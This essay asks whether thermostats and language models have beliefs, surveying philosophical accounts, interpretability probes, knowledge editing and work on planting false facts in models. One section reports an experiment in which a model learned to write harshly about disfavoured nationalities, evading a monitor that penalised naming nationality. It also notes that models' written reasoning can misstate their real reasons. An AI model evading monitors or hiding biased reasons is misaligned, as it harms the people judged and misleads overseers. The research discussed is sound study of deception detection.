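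McGregor and colleagues also found that the beliefs they ascribed changed oddly. Suppose a machine has to ring a bell at least once but can't hear it. Its first attempt has a 90 per cent chance of working. If it worked, only the red button will ring the bell again, and if it failed, only the green button will. The machine should press green, because if the bell has already rung, the second press doesn't matter. Under their main rule for updating beliefs, the machine now believes that the bell hasn't rung.

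A person in the same position would also press green, but she would think the bell had probably rung. McGregor and colleagues showed that we can ascribe this more sensible belief to the machine too, if we change the imaginary world so that success can happen only once. Both ascriptions fit everything the machine does. The person has only one of these beliefs, and to tell which one, we would need to know more than which button she pressed.

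They mentioned that their framework also can't capture the difference between believing that a jar holds seven biscuits and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Someone may hold the first belief without ever having worked out the second, but an imaginary world with seven biscuits in the jar fits both equally well.

### What the observer has to choose

Abel and colleagues concluded that whether something is an agent depends on a "reference frame". The observer must decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to consider, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting. They pointed out that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C can be said to have the goal of doing so.

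Abel and colleagues described these choices as arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train's speed is also relative to a frame, but it is still a fact that the train passes the platform at 100 km/h. Similarly, whether the thermostat adapts to the cooler depends on whether we include its designer, and each answer is true in its own frame. They also suggested that we might choose between frames by how well they predict.

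Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argued that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does brings it closer to getting cheese, so it scores zero for that goal whether it searches every corner or goes to sleep. MacDermott and colleagues could fairly reply that they had warned against treating a lack of evidence for a goal as evidence that there is none, but the example still exposes a weakness. The searching mouse wants cheese and falsely believes the grid contains some, and a measure that compares its behaviour only with the actual grid will miss the goal because of that false belief.

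Rajcic and Søgaard also asked how we could tell whether the mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The same question applies to the thermostat, because its goal could be about the room or about its own strip. The two goals usually predict the same behaviour, but when a child holds a candle under the thermostat in a cold room, only the goal about the strip predicts that the furnace will stay off. If we count only successful predictions, we would therefore ascribe the goal about the strip.

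Rajcic and Søgaard doubted that looking inside a network would help identify its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They took this to show that goals have no standard form inside a network, though they acknowledged that the program might have been bad at telling the networks apart.

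In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success by examining a network's activity while it worked. They asked a language model to move to a goal square on a grid, one step at a time. From its internal activity they recovered a rough map of its position and the goal's, and its moves broadly agreed with that map. With such a map, an observer can judge whether a move was sensible given where the model seemed to think the goal was, which isn't possible for the mouse without cheese using measures based on behaviour.

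The model's behaviour was also hard to interpret. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were toward the key. We could call these moves mistakes or say that the model also wanted the key.

A system may also fail at a goal because it lacks the ability. To allow for this, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses simpler subtasks to estimate what each model can do, then measures how fully the model uses those abilities on a larger task. Most of the models tested did not use their abilities fully.

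### From goals to beliefs

None of the measures of goals shows that a system has beliefs. A mouse gets a high score for seeking cheese only if information about where the cheese is affects which way it goes. A thermostat's strip also supplies information, about temperature, that affects whether the heat comes on. The score doesn't depend on whether the system can use the information for anything else.

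The same behaviour can also come from many combinations of goals and beliefs, so even in principle we can't work out what a system wants from what it does unless we know what it believes, and vice versa. A man who walks past a restaurant may not be hungry, or he may think it is closed. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how well we can predict what a system will do in new situations using beliefs inferred from its behaviour. But they assumed that a world model guides the system, which we would have to establish for a thermostat.

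*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a test that works whatever the system's goals are, provided that it reports its beliefs. If the system acts on the belief it reports, its action should give us no information about the truth beyond what the report gives. Suppose a weather forecaster says on many mornings that the chance of rain is 30 per cent. If she takes an umbrella on exactly the mornings when it later rains, she is acting on something she hasn't told us.

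We can try this test on the standard thermostat with a screen that shows McCarthy's three beliefs. When the room is at 20 °C, the screen shows "The room is OK" whether the furnace is off or on. But we can tell from whether the furnace is on which limit the room last crossed, and the screen doesn't show that. So the thermostat must act on more than the belief on the screen. A screen that showed which limit the room last crossed would pass the test, but so would a screen on a light switch that showed which way somebody last pushed it.

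## Whether language models have beliefs, 2022–2026

We understand completely how a thermostat works, but it has hardly any behaviour to interpret. Language models produce far more behaviour, and we understand them less well. A chatbot will write pages on almost any subject, but much of that text can't express its beliefs, even if it has any. For example, if asked, it will write a speech arguing that the Earth is flat, and then a rebuttal.

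Engineers first train a language model to predict text. They give it a huge amount of human writing and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. They call the result a base model. Further training gives it the steady, helpful manner of an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

McCarthy thought a good set of beliefs for a machine should include whatever it asserts, unless it is lying. This condition is hard to apply to chatbots, which, unlike thermostats, make assertions, and make too many. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had a copy of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and proposed to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Shevlin points out in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) that such claims have no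 connection with anything the system can do.

He also gives a general reason to distrust what chatbots write about their own minds. People often write about what they think and feel, so a program trained to continue human writing will produce similar sentences whether or not they are true of it. This reason is weaker for sentences about the world. A chatbot writes that Paris is the capital of France because people wrote it, and they wrote it because it is true. But people who wrote "I'm tired" were describing themselves, so their words are not evidence about the program. If a chatbot has beliefs, then, its statements about Paris are better evidence of them than its statements about itself.

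### Denying that they believe anything

Some people deny that language models have any mental states. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge called a language model "just a statistical algorithm", and others say it only predicts the next word. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this kind of argument the "just an X" fallacy.

Shevlin's answer draws on the cognitive scientist David Marr, who held that we can describe an information-processing system by its purpose, by the procedure it follows, or by the parts that carry it out. The purpose of our sense of temperature, for example, is to detect when our surroundings are too hot or too cold. The procedure compares signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive nerve cells, and the parts are nerves running from the skin to the brain. All three descriptions can be true of Anna, and none of them shows that she doesn't believe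 the room is cold.

But "it's just a metal strip and a switch" is a fair reply to McCarthy about the thermostat, because a short description of those parts predicts everything the device does. Nobody can predict a chatbot's answer by working through billions of weights, and knowing that it predicts the next word isn't enough to work out which word. We can usually predict the answer better by asking what a helpful and well-informed person would write. Someone who denies that the chatbot has beliefs should therefore say what it lacks.

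*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that language models can't have the kind of intentions that meaningful speech requires. It allows that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the models' outputs. That is reasonable, since we can learn the temperature from a thermometer that has no beliefs. But the argument is about meaning and is hard to extend to belief. Intentions depend partly on beliefs, so anyone who thinks language models have beliefs will probably doubt the premise that they lack intentions.

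Another candidate is human psychology. Shevlin describes Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's theory that beliefs form automatically, make us uncomfortable when we meet evidence against them, and tend to grow stronger over time. If all this is essential to belief, language models almost certainly have no beliefs. But requiring discomfort seems too narrowly human. If a man stopped minding when people contradicted him, his beliefs could still be true or false and guide what he did, and they might respond better to evidence.

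A language model fits Dretske's theory of belief better than the standard thermostat, which the theory excluded because the device learned nothing. Training strengthens some of a model's inner states because they help it predict text, much as training gave the rat's brain state control over its paw. But the model's states might be about the world or only about words, just as the thermostat's state might be about the room or only about its own metal strip.

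### Playing a part

In 2023 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested that we think of chatbots as playing roles. If a chatbot is playing a Victorian detective, we can use the detective's beliefs to predict what it will write, without assuming that anyone really holds them. This would also explain Claudius's blazer, since Claudius was playing a shopkeeper and a human shopkeeper would wear clothes.

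Shanahan and his colleagues were cautious about whether chatbots have mental states beneath the roles they play. Shevlin examines a stronger view, that there is only the role. His practical worry about this view is that companies design some chatbots to make people forget they are dealing with a fiction. The view could still be true even if such designs make it hard to live by.

His more serious objection is that a role normally has someone playing it. We explain an angry character's behavior by the actor's real intention to seem angry. If the chatbot has no mental states, it is unclear why treating it as a character lets us predict it so well. A defender could reply that the people who wrote the training text supplied all the intelligence. Shevlin compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. He thinks the comparison suits base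 models, which drift from one voice to another, better than modern assistants, which keep up a consistent character while dealing with photographs and web pages that none of those writers had seen.

This doesn't show that a chatbot has intentions like an actor's. But suppose you show the chatbot a photo of today's railway timetable and ask it, while it is still playing the detective, which train reaches Brighton first. If it reliably gets such questions right, something in the system must carry information about the trains, and the chatbot would need the same information to answer as a pirate. To play a flat-Earther well, it must also keep track of what other people think about the Earth so that it can contradict them. If a chatbot has beliefs of its own, they are probably states like these, which stay the same when the role changes.

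### The whole hog

Cappelen and Dever defend the opposite extreme, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis. They argue that ChatGPT understands language and has knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans, though they set consciousness aside. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that this is unusual, because most people on either side argue about particular mental capacities.

Cappelen and Dever begin with everyday observations. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. If you tell it that it has named the wrong author for a book, it admits the mistake. They then add claims that link one mental capacity to another. Something that reliably answers many different questions about a subject correctly knows about that subject, and it believes whatever it knows. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.

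McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, whereas Cappelen and Dever think the case for each is stronger when the others are present. But the absence of one quality can also weaken the case for others. If answering a question requires intentions, someone convinced that ChatGPT has no intentions will conclude that it never really answers a question, and will reject the observation Cappelen and Dever started from. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about these systems to deep disagreements about language and cognition, which fits this case.

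The argument may also extend beyond language models. Suppose Anna replaces her thermostat with a talking weather station that correctly tells her the temperature, the humidity, the wind speed or yesterday's high when she asks. In everyday English, we would say that it reliably answers a variety of questions about the weather. If Cappelen and Dever's connections hold, it therefore knows and believes things about the weather.

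Cappelen and Dever could reply that the connections are only strong evidence, which stronger evidence can outweigh. For the weather station, the stronger evidence is our knowledge that it only matches each question to a sensor. That is a good reply, but it means that a system's inner workings can matter, and Cappelen and Dever say their conclusions don't depend on how ChatGPT works inside. Block's table of conversations raises the same difficulty, because it answers every question sensibly by looking up what to print.

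They also contrast ChatGPT with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They argue that the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but lasts through long conversations with a modern model. Freire and colleagues respond that a model's accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even a perfectly consistent model might only produce a stronger illusion. The second point is true but proves little by itself, since any evidence from behaviour might mislead us.

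In much of the book, Cappelen and Dever reply to people who name something that ChatGPT lacks, such as a body or any contact with the things it describes. They often answer that some human beings lack it too. For example, we don't deny beliefs to people who are completely paralysed, which shows that moving around isn't necessary for belief. But a paralysed person has a great deal else that ChatGPT may lack, so the example doesn't show that something could lack all these things at once and still have beliefs.

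*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views contain human-centred assumptions, but adds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect them too. If so, the everyday observation that ChatGPT "understands the question" may not be a neutral starting point.

### Minimal agents

Shevlin is more sympathetic to a middle position, on which language models may have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which require a particular inner mechanism, from "shallow" ones, which don't. Some people report having no mental images but do well at tasks that others do by picturing things, such as working out how an object would look if it were rotated. We say they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery, so imagery is a deep concept.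 By contrast, if a friend avoids meat and campaigns against factory farms, we say he believes that eating meat is wrong, and we don't ask how his brain works. This suggests belief is a fairly shallow concept.

Fodor would disagree, since he thought belief requires structured inner representations. Shevlin replies that the right account depends on what we want to explain. Insects' eyes detect light with a different type of cell from ours. A biologist who studies only vertebrates might treat our type as essential to vision, but one who studies all animals needs an account that includes both. Similarly, researchers who want to understand intelligent systems in general may need a broader account of belief than those who study people.

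A broad enough account of belief might count chess computers as believers, and then thermostats too. Shevlin answers that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess and lead to no conclusions about anything else. A language model has belief-like states about nearly everything that people put into words, and it can combine them, so it meets the condition of general inference that the thermostat failed.

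Shevlin also suggests replacing the yes-or-no question with several scales, such as how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states, and how much feeling goes with it. Some human states score oddly on these scales. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often don't work out what this would imply about the rest of the world. A language model's states may combine more freely than this delusion does and involve no feeling. They may also be less durable, since a model often loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends.

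The standard thermostat scores zero for combination and feeling, and only a little for evidence, since its switch responds only to temperature. These scales describe the differences better than a yes-or-no answer, but they don't tell us how high something must score to have beliefs. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationist views like Dennett's ascribe too many mental states to artificial systems.

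### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes a way to discuss what chatbots believe without first settling whether they believe anything. A system has a "quasi-belief" that something is so if we can read its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of a believer. This is what interpretationists such as Dennett mean by "belief". But Chalmers is only defining a new word, not offering a theory of belief, as Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*.

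The idea of quasi-belief has precedents in Dennett's "belief-analogues" (1971) and McCarthy's "weak" mental qualities (1987). Unlike thermostats, chatbots raise the question of who has the quasi-beliefs, because many people talk to copies of the same model at the same time. If you tell one copy that your cat is called Miso, the copy talking to your neighbour will give no sign of knowing it. Chalmers therefore ascribes quasi-beliefs to a separate virtual entity for each conversation and its memory, rather than to the model as a whole.

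The thermostat seems to have quasi-beliefs too, since McCarthy showed how to interpret it as believing that the room is too cold. Chalmers (2025) makes a similar claim in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He says a thermostat has "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. For example, it might represent that the temperature is 60 degrees Fahrenheit and aim for 70.

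Even this seems too generous to the standard thermostat. Chalmers says most theories of content appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses the state, or both. The bend of the strip carries information about the exact temperature. But the switch responds only when the temperature crosses a limit, so nothing in the device uses the difference between 19.7 and 20.3 °C. If use matters, the thermostat doesn't represent the temperature as any particular number.

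The thermostat's quasi-beliefs are also unclear, because the two rival sets of beliefs described earlier both fit everything it does. Unless "appropriate" rules one of them out, the thermostat has both, though they are hard to reconcile. Congdon observes that we could ascribe quasi-desires even to ELIZA. The term can still be useful, since it was meant to leave the hard question open, but these cases show that we say very little about a chatbot when we say only that it has quasi-beliefs.

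### Reading beliefs from the inside

Chalmers's 2025 paper proposes looking inside AI systems for their beliefs and goals. He imagines a "thought logging" program that would examine a system's internal activity and list its current judgements and goals. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move would win.

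To build such a log, researchers would need to identify whole propositions, not just concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might represent an order to kill humans or an order not to. They would also need to identify attitudes, since believing there has been an earthquake is very different from wanting one. The same problem made it hard to say whether the thermostat's closed switch was a report or a command.

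Current methods do only part of this. In 2024 researchers used sparse autoencoders to break down the activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. The researchers could interpret just under half of the units. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, Claude kept writing about the bridge. But making Claude think of the bridge isn't the same as finding something it believes about the bridge.

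An experiment with the board game Othello came closer to finding beliefs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a network to play the game. They then trained a second program, called a probe, which could accurately tell from the network's internal activity whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or nothing. When they changed the activity to represent a white piece in place of a black one, the network made moves that suited a white piece, so it was using this information to play.

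This is some evidence that a network trained to predict symbols can represent what they describe. Language is a harder case because a list of moves determines the position of every Othello piece, while a page of writing leaves most facts about the world undetermined.

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards for deciding whether an inner state represents what a model believes. We can apply them to the thermostat's switch:

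| Standard | What it requires | The standard thermostat's switch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually right about things the model should know | It is usually right about which limit the room last crossed |
| Coherence | The state for one claim fits the states for related claims | It has no related claims to fit |
| Uniformity | The state works the same way for different subjects | It has only one subject |
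| Use | The state affects what the model does | It turns the furnace on and off |

A language model can fail the test of coherence. Suppose a probe gives a 90 per cent probability that Paris is the capital of France and a 40 per cent probability that it isn't. The two should add up to 100 per cent, so the probe hasn't found a coherent belief. A model can also fail the test of uniformity, because a pattern that marks true statements about cities might not mark true statements about chemistry.

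The thermostat meets the standards for accuracy and use, and nothing it does violates the other two. This shows that the standards help us find a system's beliefs only if we already have reason to think it has some. That is not an objection to Herrmann and Levinstein, who designed the standards for systems with many states that might be beliefs.

### Planting a false fact

Researchers can also plant a false fact in a model and see what else changes. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and his colleagues on the model GPT-J. They found a middle layer that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in", and edited it so that the model answered "Rome" instead of "Paris". The edited model also told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

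But when other researchers gave a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could normally recall this whether asked about the tower or the city. So the edit seems to have changed a habit of completing certain sentences more than it changed a belief, although people also find some facts easier to recall in one direction than in the other.

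In 2025 Stewart Slocum and his colleagues tested how deeply a model holds a planted fact. They checked whether the model applied the fact to indirectly related questions, such as rough numerical estimates that depend on it through several steps, and whether it gave the fact up when challenged. They also used probes to check whether the model's internal activity for the planted fact resembled its activity for facts it had learned in the ordinary way.

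Telling the model a fact in a prompt, or editing its weights directly, didn't implant the fact deeply. Training it on many artificial documents that took the fact for granted often did, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile and were represented differently inside the model.

These results support ascribing beliefs to language models, because they are what we would expect if a model's states were connected to one another. Models, like people, more easily accept a false claim that fits with everything else they accept than one that conflicts with it. This could not happen in a thermostat. An engineer can rewire its switch to mean whatever she likes, because nothing else in the device could conflict with the new meaning.

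### Lying and changing one's mind

Whether a chatbot is lying depends partly on what it believes. AI developers would like a detector that warns them when a system deliberately causes false beliefs to achieve something. To test a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that developers don't have enough such examples.

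Something can mislead us without meaning to. A dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it outside may whine when it only wants to play. Its owner wrongly thinks it needs the toilet, but the dog may have no idea what its owner thinks. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, is trying to change what his opponent believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests it is acting from habit rather than bluffing.

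The same doubt arises about AI systems. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalize. It might have been hiding its reason, or it might only have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the second is more likely, but say further investigation is needed to tell.

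Researchers often get a chatbot to deceive by placing it in a fictional situation that encourages deception. But the chatbot may treat this as a request to role-play a liar, and not intend to mislead anybody.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Suppose a chatbot normally says that a drug causes headaches. A company then tells it in a prompt that new trials found no headaches, and the chatbot tells customers that the drug doesn't cause them. A researcher comparing the two answers might record a lie, although a person told the same thing might honestly have changed her mind. Smith and colleagues show that prompts do sometimes seem to alter what a model believes, so a contradiction between two conversations isn't enough to show that the model lied in either.

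This problem can't arise for the thermostat. When a candle makes its switch open, we don't wonder whether it secretly knows that the room is cold, because it has no second state that could disagree with its signal. To show that a chatbot is lying about the drug, we would have to find such a state. For example, we could ask it to choose a medicine for someone prone to headaches. If it avoids the drug while still telling customers that the drug is safe for people prone to headaches, it is probably lying. If it recommends the drug, the instructions have probably changed its belief. Smith and colleagues similarly recommend varying the model's circumstances and checking how its behaviour changes.

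Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of deceit. Smith and colleagues think this is a sound way to label examples from current models but doubt it will always be enough. Chalmers is more cautious, citing evidence from 2023 that such reasoning is often an inaccurate account of why a model gave its answer.

### Choosing the words

We would lose something useful if we refused to say that chatbots believe things. Suppose a coding assistant keeps suggesting Linux commands to Anna, who has a Mac. Saying "It thinks you're using Linux" explains the mistake and shows her how to correct it. McCarthy made the same point about his time-sharing system in 1979. The difference between what a system takes to be true and what it is trying to bring about could also matter a great deal to the people responsible for powerful AI systems. Shevlin adds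 that the law will need a way to determine whether an AI system deceived someone deliberately.

If we use "believe" loosely, though, people will infer more than we meant. Freire and colleagues point out that even the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker. If Anna hears that the assistant "believes" she has a Mac, she might expect it to remember this tomorrow, or to have told her everything relevant that it believes, and either expectation could be wrong.

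Several people have proposed new words to prevent this. Besides "quasi-belief", there is "belief*", the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's term for a version of belief that avoids questions about consciousness. Freire and colleagues suggest calling some AI systems "agentic tools", meaning that they can pursue goals with some independence but get those goals from the people who design and use them. Chalmers thinks there are several notions close to belief, and that disputes over which one is real belief are partly about words.

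New words can mislead people too. Chalmers introduced "quasi-belief" to leave open whether chatbots have real beliefs, but people could easily come to use it to mean that chatbots don't have them. The prefix also suggests a weaker version of human belief, but a chatbot may have belief-like states about far more subjects than any person does, even if it loses track of Anna's computer when the conversation ends.

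For most purposes, it seems better to keep the ordinary word "believes" and mention the exception that matters. Anna learns more from "it believes you have a Mac, but only until you close this window" than from "it quasi-believes you have a Mac".
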